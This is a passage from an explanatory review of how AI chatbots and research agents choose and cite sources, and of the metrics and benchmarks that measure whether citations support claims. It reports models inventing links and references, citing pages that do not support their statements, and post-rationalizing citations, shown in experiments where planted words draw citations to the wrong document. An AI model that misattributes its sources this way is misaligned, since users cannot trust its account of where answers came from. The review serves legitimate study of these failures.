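|---|---|
| Medical institutions | 36.5% |
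| Government | 31.6% |
| Professional and advocacy associations | 28.4% |
| Commercial health sites | 2.2% |
| Encyclopedias and reference works | 0.7% |
| Peer-reviewed journals | 0.4% |
| News media | 0.2% |

The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital system, received almost a quarter of all citations. Peer-reviewed journals received 40 citations. The number of research citations may be higher than that, because some journal articles are on government websites. Still, Claude evidently relied mostly on pages that institutions write for the public.

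These pages are a form of expert synthesis, but unlike a systematic review, a clinic's page on migraine normally summarizes other people's research without describing how the studies were found or how certain the evidence is. It may also give readers no references to check. Only 16 percent of the sampled pages from medical institutions listed any, compared with 39 percent of those from government.

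Such a page is probably a better source than a trial report for a patient who asks what causes a rash. The questions all came from consumers, so we can't tell from the figures what Claude would cite for a doctor. Jacques and colleagues also didn't check whether the pages supported the answers.

Claude may have supplied some of the links from memory instead of finding them by searching. Of about 836 links selected for closer study, 296 were broken, which would be surprising if Claude had just found the pages through search.

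Other products cite different sources. BrightEdge's *Institution or Platform* (2026) covers one week of American health queries in August. ChatGPT cited nih.gov, the website of the US National Institutes of Health, for 43 percent of them and the Mayo Clinic for 27 percent. Its five most-cited sites all belonged to government agencies or hospital systems. Google's AI Overviews cited YouTube more than any clinical source. Jacques and colleagues suggest that the search engine behind a model partly determines what the model cites. If so, a developer could change a model's apparent preferences by changing the search engine, without retraining the model.

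### Research agents with and without instructions

An explicit instruction can make a large difference. In *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*, Romanov and Niederer (2025) gave the deep research products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same request three times each. The request was for research articles on decomposition (splitting a model's task into smaller parts), and it excluded reviews and anything that wasn't research.

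ChatGPT and Claude cited only original research articles in all six of their runs. Gemini cited three to eight reviews in each run, along with five to ten blogs, tutorials and other non-academic pages. It also invented three references. One request and nine runs are too few to establish how often each product would comply, but they show that at least two of the products could distinguish research from reviews well enough to follow the rule.

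Even with the rule, the cited papers varied widely between runs. Romanov and Niederer measured the overlap between two runs as the number of papers cited by both divided by the number cited by at least one. Between runs of the same product, the overlap averaged 31 percent for ChatGPT, 23 percent for Claude and 9 percent for Gemini. The nine runs produced 157 different papers, and only three appeared in all nine. A reference list can therefore consist entirely of primary sources and still be a small and rather arbitrary selection.

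Agents can differ even more when they have no instruction about sources. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) had two agents each compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses 18 times. One agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the other on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

| | OpenAI agent | Anthropic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sources cited per report, on average | 7 | 35 |
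| Different sources across 18 reports | 21 | 391 |
| Average overlap between two reports | 44% | 5% |

The OpenAI agent opened official documents and searched inside them. Nine documents, mostly the companies' own filings, accounted for 94 percent of its citations. The Anthropic agent wrote its reports from search results and never opened a page, even though it had a tool for doing so.

A filing is the best source for what a company reported as revenue. It is less useful for a five-year forecast, because management has an interest in the forecast and an outside analyst may see more clearly. So the OpenAI agent's habit suits part of this task better than the rest. Sharma and Suchdev caution that the agents differed in tools and settings as well as models, and that the companies' commercial research products may behave differently.

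### ChatGPT's citations after August 2026

Most of the data on what ChatGPT cites comes from firms that help companies appear in chatbots' answers. These firms send ChatGPT many prompts and count the websites it reads and cites. They have an interest in finding that citations change quickly, since that gives customers a reason to keep paying for tracking.

Several of them reported a sudden change on 8 August. Searchable's *ChatGPT's research depth doubled* (2026) is based on prompts about more than 5,000 brands. The number of pages ChatGPT listed as consulted rose from 11.6 to 22.5 per answer, and the share of its searches restricted to one named website rose from 0.2 to 18 percent. The table divides each site's share of the pages consulted on 9–13 August by its share on 1–7 August, so 1 means no change.

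| Website | New share divided by old share |
|---|---|
| fda.gov, the US drug regulator | 5.5 |
| sec.gov, the US regulator that publishes company filings | 4.3 |
| nih.gov | 1.2 |
| reddit.com, a discussion site | 0.79 |
| sciencedirect.com, a library of journal articles | 0.68 |
| wikipedia.org | 0.56 |
| techradar.com, a technology news and review site | 0.27 |

In October, Southern (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* that government health, research and regulator sites had climbed ChatGPT's American citation rankings, while sites that explain a subject had fallen. Regulators gained a great deal, but a large library of original research lost about a third of its share. Southern also reported that most answers to logged-out free users involved no search.

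Companies' own pages gained too. In Searchable's data, their share of citations rose by 80 percent, even though their share of the pages consulted fell slightly. Brandlight's *The Direct Line* (2026) reports a similar change in five industries, including banking and health insurance. Between 9 August and 2 September, third parties' share of citations fell from 62.9 to 48.7 percent.

A bank's website is a primary source for its current interest rates but a poor source on whether its customers are satisfied. The figures don't separate these uses, so a move towards primary sources could also mean more reliance on sellers' descriptions of their own products.

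How much ChatGPT's behavior changed is uncertain. Searchable took the list of consulted pages from a panel that ChatGPT shows to users, so it can't tell whether ChatGPT began to read more pages or only to disclose more of them. Citations in the answers themselves don't have this problem. DEJAN (2026), another firm in the business, captured 196,692 of OpenAI's searches and found no jump on 8 August in those restricted to one site. It suspects that the two firms' results differ because they wrote their prompts in different styles.

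Reddit's decline was steeper and came slightly later. According to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations*, the tracking firm Promptwatch found that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from 3.83 percent before 8 August to 0.52 percent after 14 August. Searchable found that the share of answers using Reddit fell from 12.6 to 1.7 percent in about two days.

One set of figures measures a source's share of all citations, and the other measures the share of answers that cite it. If every answer has ten citations and one is to Reddit, Reddit has 10 percent of the citations but appears in 100 percent of the answers. Promptwatch's 3.83 percent and Searchable's 12.6 percent therefore may not conflict.

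The drop may reflect lost access to Reddit's pages rather than a judgment about their quality. Searchable found that ChatGPT's searches mentioned Reddit only 25 percent less often, while the number of Reddit pages it read fell by 87 percent. Search Engine Journal argues that the change in search methods on 8 August doesn't adequately explain the drop, and Promptwatch couldn't rule out a fault in its own data collection. Lawfare notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows the cause for sure.

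Wikipedia remained at the top of at least one ranking, *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)*, by the marketing software firm Ahrefs (Ong, 2026). The English Wikipedia received 10.1 percent of the citations to the 50 listed sites. If those sites received half of all ChatGPT citations, Wikipedia's overall share would be about 5 percent.

Whatever happened in August, the most-cited site in November was a tertiary source. But these rankings are unstable. Nine of the 50 sites were new to the list that month, and Semrush recorded an earlier fall in the share of ChatGPT's responses in which Wikipedia appeared, from about 55 percent to less than 20 percent.

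### What developers disclose

OpenAI's public statements don't make clear why the citations changed. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, links the change in searches to a 6 August announcement in which OpenAI promised paying users a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that was "more reliable with facts". The passage he quotes doesn't mention sources.

A rule about sources could be in ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's question. Willison complains that OpenAI actively obscures these instructions. He searched the most thorough collection of leaked prompts he knew of and found no new instruction to avoid Reddit, though one may still exist. Based on his own experiments, he believes that ChatGPT's search tool has a setting that accepts a list of websites.

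Anthropic has been somewhat more open, since its account of its research agents mentions the rules on source quality in their prompts.

### Why counting websites can't settle the question

Counting how often a model cites each website can show which publishers it favors, but not whether it favors primary sources, because most large sites hold several kinds of document.

| Website | A primary source it may hold | A secondary or tertiary source it may hold |
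|---|---|---|
| nih.gov | The abstract of a trial report | A systematic review, or a leaflet for patients |
| fda.gov | The letter approving a drug | A consumer guide to side effects |
| sec.gov | A company's annual report | A guide to investing |
| A manufacturer's site | The terms of a warranty | An article about somebody else's research |

How often a chatbot cites a domain doesn't show whether it prefers primary sources. Suppose two chatbots each cite nih.gov in 43 percent of their health answers, but one links to trial abstracts and the other to patient leaflets. They get the same score, although the first roughly follows the rule of going to the original and the second relies on digests. Either could also switch from one kind of page to the other without changing its score.

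Whether a cited page is a primary source depends on the question. A letter approving a drug is primary on the regulator's decision but secondary on the trials. For some narrow questions, the website alone is a reasonable guide to whether the source is primary, as when someone asks what a political party promises and the model cites the party's own site.

An auditor would therefore have to open a sample of the cited pages and classify each one by the claim it accompanies. The sample should come from the product people use. *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a test of whether OpenAI's service for developers could stand in for ChatGPT. The API matched the websites that ChatGPT cited more often than the exact pages, so it is less reliable for an audit that depends on the exact pages. The auditor would also need to check separately whether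 each page supports the claim.

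## Measuring whether a cited source supports the claim

An auditor can check whether a cited page exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is an adequate source for the user's purpose. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, distinguishes these questions and warns that a chatbot's list of links often shows only that the pages exist. Most research on AI citations concerns whether the page supports the claim. The dispute over primary and secondary sources is about whether the source is adequate, which the usual measures of support don't assess.

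### From "according to" to a score

The standard definition of support comes from a 2021 Google paper, *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues). A statement $s$ is "attributable to identified sources" (AIS) if a typical listener would accept the sentence "According to $P$, $s$", where $P$ is the passage that the system offers as evidence. In the paper's example, the passage gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes the test, because a listener can work out his age from the two dates.

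The test doesn't depend on whether $P$ is true. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately don't judge whether statements are factual, and they leave source quality to separate measures.

People are slow and expensive raters, so researchers automated the test with entailment models, which are trained to decide whether one text implies another. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built the first benchmark of this kind, ALCE. Let $\phi(x, s)$ be 1 if the entailment model decides that text $x$ implies sentence $s$, and 0 if it doesn't. If sentence $s_i$ cites the set of passages $C_i$, its citation recall is

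$$\text{recall}(s_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C_i \neq \emptyset \text{ and } \phi(C_i, s_i) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The recall of the whole answer is the average over its sentences. Citation precision looks for useless citations. A citation $c$ is irrelevant if it doesn't support the sentence by itself and the other citations support the sentence without it:

$$\phi(c, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C_i \setminus \{c\}, s_i) = 1$$

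ALCE gives a citation a precision score of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. An answer's precision is the average of its citations' scores. ALCE's recall scores matched human judgments of the same citations 85.1 percent of the time, and its precision scores matched 77.6 percent of the time.

A high citation score doesn't show that the model used the source, since the model may have written the sentence first and found a matching page afterwards (post-rationalization). A high score also doesn't make the answer useful. A system that copies the top search result and cites it gets almost perfect citation scores, which is why ALCE also grades fluency and correctness.

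### A trial and a blog with the same score

Suppose a model writes four sentences about a drug.

| Sentence | Citations | Recall | Score of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main trial enrolled 4,000 patients | The trial report | 1 | 1 |
| The drug can cause dizziness | The patient leaflet; a page on the manufacturer's history | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Doctors often prescribe it to older people | None | 0 | |
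| It costs less than its rivals | None | 0 | |

Two of the four sentences have support, so recall is 2/4. Two of the three citations are useful, so precision is 2/3.

If we replace the trial report with a blog post that repeats the number of patients, recall is still 2/4 and precision still 2/3, because the blog post also implies the first sentence. The formulas have no term for who wrote a page or how the writer knew, so they cannot reflect any source hierarchy.

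Citing the blog can even produce higher scores than citing the trial report. If the blogger had mistyped the number as 40,000 and the model had copied it, a link to the blog would leave both scores unchanged, while a link to the trial report would lower recall to 1/4 and precision to 1/3. The lower scores are in a sense correct, because the report contradicts the sentence. But an auditor who looked only at the scores would prefer the answer that cites the blog, even though that citation hides the mistake.

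Citing both a review and a trial can also lower the score. A review may support all of the sentence "Twelve trials, the largest with 4,000 patients, found that the drug prevents strokes," while the report of the largest trial supports only the part about that trial's size. ALCE would count the trial report as irrelevant, although a careful reader might want it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles partial support badly. They did not mean to discourage extra citations, and a second source that supports the whole sentence would still count as relevant.

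### Benchmarks that grade the source

Some benchmarks score a model's citations against sources chosen in advance. *MCiteBench* (2025) compares them with the correct sources for each question, so citing an unlisted blog instead of a listed trial report would count as an error. *DEER* (2025) describes a looser version, RigorousBench, which checks citations against a curated list of trustworthy links. On the open web, however, a model may find an equally good source that nobody listed.

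Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, grade the page itself. They collected 3,996 sources from 12 AI and search systems in response to 100 questions, and an AI grader rated each page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including relevance, neutrality, freshness, the site's authority and the clarity of the layout. For factual accuracy, a page gets 5 if it cites primary sources for its claims and 4 if it cites news. The rubric equates primary sources with government, educational and scientific ones.

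This rewards a page for citing primary sources, not for being one. Read literally, it could give a 5 to a blog that links to the trial but not to a diary that cites nothing. The other qualities suit a consumer better than a historian, so a wartime propaganda leaflet would presumably get 1 for neutrality even if the question was about wartime propaganda.

Relevance, accuracy and neutrality count 1.5 times as much as the other five qualities, and Jin and colleagues scale the total so that a perfect page gets 100. The maximum before scaling is $5 \times (3 \times 1.5 + 5) = 47.5$. A page that drops from 5 to 4 on accuracy loses $1.5/47.5$ of the maximum, or 3.2 points, and one that improves from 3 to 5 on layout gains $2/47.5$, or 4.2 points. A tidy news page can therefore outscore a cluttered page that cites primary sources. GPT-5 came first with 89.1, and Google's top five search results scored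 79.9.

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which covers news, comes closest to scoring the source hierarchy. It sorts each cited source into one of six types: primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal. It separately flags media outlets whose editorial independence is compromised by state control, then converts the type and the flag into a score from 0 to 100.

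Experts applied these types consistently, with an agreement of 0.83 (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) on about 150 citations set aside for testing. An AI judge reproduced their labels reasonably well, with an average F1 score of 0.75 out of 1 across the six types. So the label "primary" is workable for news, even though which sources count as primary depends on the question.

The final score is still a fixed ranking based only on the type and the flag, so it can't reward a model for choosing a scholarly source for one claim and a court record for another. Wilde and colleagues plan to deduct points for sources cited outside their area of competence, which would partly address this. They leave out answers that cite nothing, so a model can't lose points for failing to cite sources.

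Other researchers grade whole websites. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) covers 61,212 references in 7,583 of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. The cited sites had higher quality scores than the ordinary results on the same page, although the four most cited were YouTube, Wikipedia, Facebook and Instagram. A site's score has the same weakness as a count of its citations.

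A good source score doesn't guarantee good citations either. *DREAM* (2026) compared three open-source research agents, and the one with the best sources cited almost nothing in its reports. An auditor could combine the two kinds of score by counting a citation only if the source supports the sentence and suits the kind of claim. In the drug example, replacing the trial report with the blog would then lower precision from 2/3 to 1/3. But someone would have to judge what suits each claim, and that is the laborious part of auditing any flexible rule.

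### How often citations support the claim

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SourceCheckup, which splits each medical answer into statements and checks them against the cited sources. The evaluation covered seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 percent of answers were not fully supported. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of statements had no support, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

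Those last two figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster, with several in some answers and none in others. If they were spread at random, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only $0.7^5 \approx 17$ percent of the time, but slightly more than half of GPT-4o's answers were fully supported.

SourceCheckup uses GPT-4 as its judge. In the preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), GPT-4's judgments matched those of a panel of doctors 88 percent of the time. The doctors agreed with one another less often, according to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI.

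Deep research agents write longer reports with many more links. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 100 research tasks written by specialists. An AI judge extracted each statement with its link, merged duplicates, and decided whether the linked page supported the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of statement-link pairs that the judge found supported, and effective citations are the number of supported pairs per task.

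| System | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 94.0% | 9.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 |

Reporting both numbers matters because accuracy alone favors a model that makes only a few safe statements. Gemini had more unsupported citations than Claude had citations in total, but it also had 11 times as many supported citations as Claude.

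In May 2026, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers published lower figures for newer models in *Cited but Not Verified*. They tested 14 models on 130 questions, checking whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim's specific facts.

| Model | Working links | Relevant pages | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
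| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all 11 models from the leading companies, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of the linked pages were relevant, but the share of claims supported by their sources ranged from 39 to 77 percent. A working link to a page on the right topic is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

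Onweller and colleagues call the last measure factual accuracy, which is misleading because a true claim with the wrong link fails. A claim fails if the cited page contradicts it, omits it or leaves it uncertain.

The scores also depend on which sentences a link covers. Onweller and colleagues apply a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose a paragraph has four sentences and one link at the end, and the linked page supports only the last two sentences. By their method, support is 2/4. By ALCE's rules, only the last sentence has a citation, so recall is 1/4 and precision is 1/1. All three scores are defensible but not comparable, which is one reason not to treat the difference between this study and *DeepResearch Bench* as a decline.

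### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls (searches and page visits) an agent could make before writing its report.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall was 42 percentage points, while the shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92 percent. Onweller and colleagues think the models had too much information to keep track of. If so, this is a problem for an agent that reads forty trial reports instead of one review, because it needs many more tool calls and has more chances to attach a finding to the wrong trial.

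The samples were probably small, however. For Claude Opus 4.6 at ten tool calls, 92.3 percent of links worked and 74.4 percent of claims were supported, which matches 36 and 29 out of 39 citations. A sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The fall for GPT-5.4 is too large to dismiss as sampling error. But an agent that has read more may make more specific claims, which are harder to support, so lower support doesn't necessarily mean a worse report.

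### Long, blocked and missing pages

Judging support from shortened pages could put original documents at a disadvantage. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, for the relevance judge. They mention no limit for the factual-support judge, but their pseudocode gives both judges the same page text, so it is unclear whether the limit applied there too.

If the judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each source, the scores would be biased against long primary sources. A trial report might have 60,000 characters, and the first 5,000 would cover little more than the abstract and part of the introduction. The judge would mark a correct citation to a table of side effects near the end as unsupported. It would receive the full text of a 4,000-character news story about the same trial, so an agent that cited the story would score better.

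Blocked pages cause a similar bias. Onweller and colleagues count a link as broken if the website refuses automated access or asks for payment. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports such refusals for 6.6 to 17.0 percent of links in one test, depending on the model, with most coming from academic publishers. An audit with a real browser found that 99.7 percent of the refused pages were live, so Rao and colleagues did not count them as failed links. Onweller and colleagues' stricter rule could penalize a model for linking to a journal article but not for linking to a blog about the article.

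Rao and colleagues mainly wanted to separate stale links from invented ones, so they looked up each failed link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classified a link as stale if the archive had a copy, which showed that the page had once existed, and as invented if it had none. Across ten models and agents, 5 to 18 percent of links failed and 3 to 13 percent appeared to be invented.

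| System | Failed links | Stale | Apparently invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |

Stale and invented links need different remedies. A stale link suggests the model found a real page through an outdated index, while an invented one suggests it wrote an address from memory or blended several. Rao and colleagues call their rates of invention lower bounds, but the rates could also be too high, because the archive is incomplete and a real page it never copied would count as invented. This error could affect obscure original documents more than popular articles about them.

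Invented links are probably the easiest citation problem to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote a link checker in 83 lines of code and let three newer models use it to correct their answers. The share of links confirmed as broken fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker couldn't classify another 10 to 20 percent of links, though most of those the researchers sampled were live or merely blocked. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the checker but kept proposing links the checker had flagged.

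### When the judge is wrong

Many of these figures depend on an AI judge, and judges make mistakes in a consistent direction. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on 624 pairs of claims and sources, with errors planted in about 60 percent of the claims. One altered claim described the Taylor series in calculus as a finite sum and cited a textbook that defines it as infinite, so the source was relevant but didn't support the claim.

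The judges caught most of the planted errors, rejecting about 86 percent of even the subtlest kinds. But they also rejected between 18 and 47 percent of the citations that did support their claims. If 80 percent of a model's citations supported their claims, judges with these error rates would report between 42 and 65 percent, assuming they accepted no bad citations. The figures in *Cited but Not Verified*, which comes from the same group, may therefore be too low.

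It is hard to tell how much too low the figure is. Only about 115 of the pairs in this test (18.4 percent) were supported, and all of them came from one deliberately difficult document. Ordinary citations may be easier to judge. Paying for a better judge might not help much. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but their scores on factual support were statistically indistinguishable.

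Mistakes like these can shape future models, because developers increasingly use AI judges to reward models during training. Leung and colleagues warn that an overly strict judge could train a model to hedge or to cite less. A judge that checks only whether a source supports the claim might also train the model to prefer pages whose wording matches the model's own, and a short summary often matches better than a long original.

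*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight automatic scorers with human judgments of support on several datasets. The table gives the probability that a scorer rates a randomly chosen supported sentence above an unsupported one, so 0.50 is equivalent to chance.

| Scorer | Short claims (AttributedQA) | Long answers (LFQA) |
|---|---|---|
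| General entailment model | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| MiniCheck, a model built for checking claims | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| BERTScore, which compares texts for similarity | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Word overlap | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The entailment model that scored best on short claims was useless on the long answers, where counting shared words worked much better. The same model was the best scorer on another set of long answers, so length alone doesn't explain the failure. MiniCheck, also an entailment model, did well on both datasets, so the problem isn't with entailment models in general. No scorer was close to the best on every dataset, and on questions written by experts, even the best reached only 0.62.

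Researchers who report an ALCE-style score for a new kind of document therefore need to check their scorer against human judgments of such documents. Ding and colleagues found that an AI judge avoided the worst failures, but it cost about 100 times as much, gave varying answers and wasn't always the best.

### Which step breaks the citation

Research agents often divide the work, so a finding may pass through several summaries before it reaches the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced unsupported sentences back through three open-source systems. In a typical design, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's output with its own input and looked for four kinds of error:

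- **Hallucination:** the input doesn't support the sentence.
- **Uncited input reliance:** the sentence depends on input that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the input had a citation, but the agent dropped it.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept some of the necessary citations and lost others.

Citation recall was 58.7 percent for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 percent for MS-Agent and 7.1 percent for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. In AI-Q, 84.7 percent of the errors in the final reports came from the orchestrator. About 30 percent of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation problems, so in many cases the system had found support for a claim but didn't cite it correctly.

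The method may exaggerate the orchestrator's share of the errors. It works backwards from the finished report and stops at the first agent it finds to have made an error. If the researcher invented a figure and the orchestrator then dropped the citation, the error is attributed to the orchestrator. When the agents were sampled separately, AI-Q's researcher made errors in 70.8 percent of its sentences, compared with 30.9 percent for the orchestrator.

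Agents that condensed one document at a time were far more reliable. MS-Agent's summaries of single documents had mistakes in 0.9 percent of sampled sentences, compared with 62.0 percent for AI-Q's searcher, which summarized all the results of a search together. The two systems use different models, which may explain part of the difference, but the result fits the evidence that models extract findings from one document better than they combine several.

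Hirsch and colleagues then tried two fixes for AI-Q on 50 tasks. The first added an instruction to the orchestrator: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." The second replaced the researcher's notes with extracts copied from the pages the notes cited.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| With the added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% |
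| With extracts in place of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |

The standard errors for recall are between three and four points, so the gain of about five points is uncertain. Report quality did not noticeably change. The second repair lets the orchestrator read each page's text instead of another model's account of it, which applies the advice to go to the original within the agent. It works the same way whether the page is a trial report or a blog.

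## Measuring whether the model used the source it cites

A page can fully support a sentence that the model wrote without using it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, therefore set three conditions for a faithful citation:

1. The model retrieved the document.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document causally affected the statement.

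Citation recall and precision cover only the second condition.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany. The model retrieves one document that names Berlin as the capital and another about Berlin's nightlife, answers "Berlin" and cites the first. If the model took the answer from that document, the citation is faithful. But the model may have produced the answer from its training and then looked for a document that matched. The document would still support the answer, but the model wouldn't have relied on it, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The answer and citation are the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell them apart. A model might also cite the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin", but checking whether the document supports the answer would catch that error.

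Wallat and colleagues consider a system unfaithful by design if it writes the answer first and looks for citations afterwards. Anthropic's research system adds its citations last, so although it may well cite the pages it used to write each sentence, this isn't guaranteed.

How much it matters whether a model used the source it cites depends on the citation's purpose. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) distinguishes corroborative citations, which support a statement, from contributive citations, which identify where it came from. Users who want to check a claim need only a corroborative citation, so citing the primary source can help them even if the model never read it. Another argument for primary sources is that retelling adds errors, but this applies only if the model used the primary source. If it copied a mistake from a secondary source, citing the original instead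 would leave the mistake in the answer.

### Planting words in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They used real questions whose answers are in Wikipedia.

1. The model answered each question from five retrieved passages and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short cited statement from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and pasted it at the end of a different document.
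3. The model answered the question again with the altered document among its sources.
4. The researchers checked whether it now cited the altered document for that statement.

| Document that received the words | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A relevant document the model had not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

A model that cites documents as evidence has no reason to cite the altered one, because a couple of stray words are not evidence. These rates cover only the 63 to 70 percent of reruns in which the old statement reappeared. For random documents, there were 936 such runs, with 116 citations of the altered document. That is about 12 percent of those runs, or about 9 percent of all 1,344.

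The 57 percent figure is how often one model cited a relevant document after researchers had tampered with it, not the share of ordinary citations that are post-rationalized. The abstract makes the two easy to confuse by describing the result as up to 57 percent of citations lacking faithfulness. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Dongxin Guo (2026) drops the "up to" in one passage and applies the figure to RAG citations in general.

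### A reproduction with a control

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026), using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters. They required one citation per sentence and planted four consecutive words from the model's own answer.

In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

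A model might have cited the altered passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore added a control and subtracted its rate:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{words not planted})$$

The table gives the results for relevant passages that the model had not cited for the claim.

| Question set | With planted words | Without them | Difference |
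|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52/371 | 0/371 | 14.0 points |
| QAMPARI | 29/319 | 0/319 | 9.1 points |
| HAGRID | 64/433 | 0/433 | 14.8 points |
| RAGTruth | 25/864 | 0/864 | 2.9 points |

The control rate had to be zero because the researchers chose a passage that the original answer had not cited for that claim. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model's settings made it give the same answer to the same prompt every time. With random passages, the control rate could have been above zero, but models cited the unrelated passage in only 17 of 7,625 runs without planted words.

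So the control doesn't explain why the rate on Natural Questions was 14 percent in this study and 57 percent for Command R+. The format may explain part of the gap, because Command R+ could cite several documents for one statement and so add the altered document while keeping the right one, whereas Qwen could cite only one. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every run, whether or not the planted words reappeared in the new answer. They found that those words came back in 60 to 74 percent of answers even with nothing planted, because the model had written them before.

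The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. With the planted words, the model cited the altered passage somewhere in its answer in 79 to 90 percent of runs. Without them, it cited the passage in 100 percent, because the researchers had picked passages that the answer already cited. Subtracting the control rate gives −10.4 to −21.1 percentage points, so the high raw rates are an artefact of how the researchers chose the passages.

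The artefact disappears under stricter scoring. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the matching claim, the attributable rate was 10.6 to 19.7 points, although only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues also say they looked for citations of the planted statement itself, so their 55 percent may not be an artefact.

Khan and Bhuyan mainly wanted to know whether reinforcement learning makes citations more faithful. They compared the Qwen model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. In 12 comparisons, the agents' rates differed from the original model's by between −1.6 and +4.3 points. The only statistically significant difference was for R-Search, which did 3.0 points worse than the original model on RAGTruth.

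This null result is limited because the study could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, and the agents had to use five supplied passages instead of searching for themselves. But the result is unsurprising, since the rewards didn't depend on which passage an agent cited. Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalizing a model during training whenever its citation follows planted words.

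Some of the changed citations may have been reasonable, because the altered passage does contain the planted words and the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but have not checked by hand how often it applies. It is a weak justification for citing the cartoon, since the planted words "Heath Ledger plays the" don't name the role.

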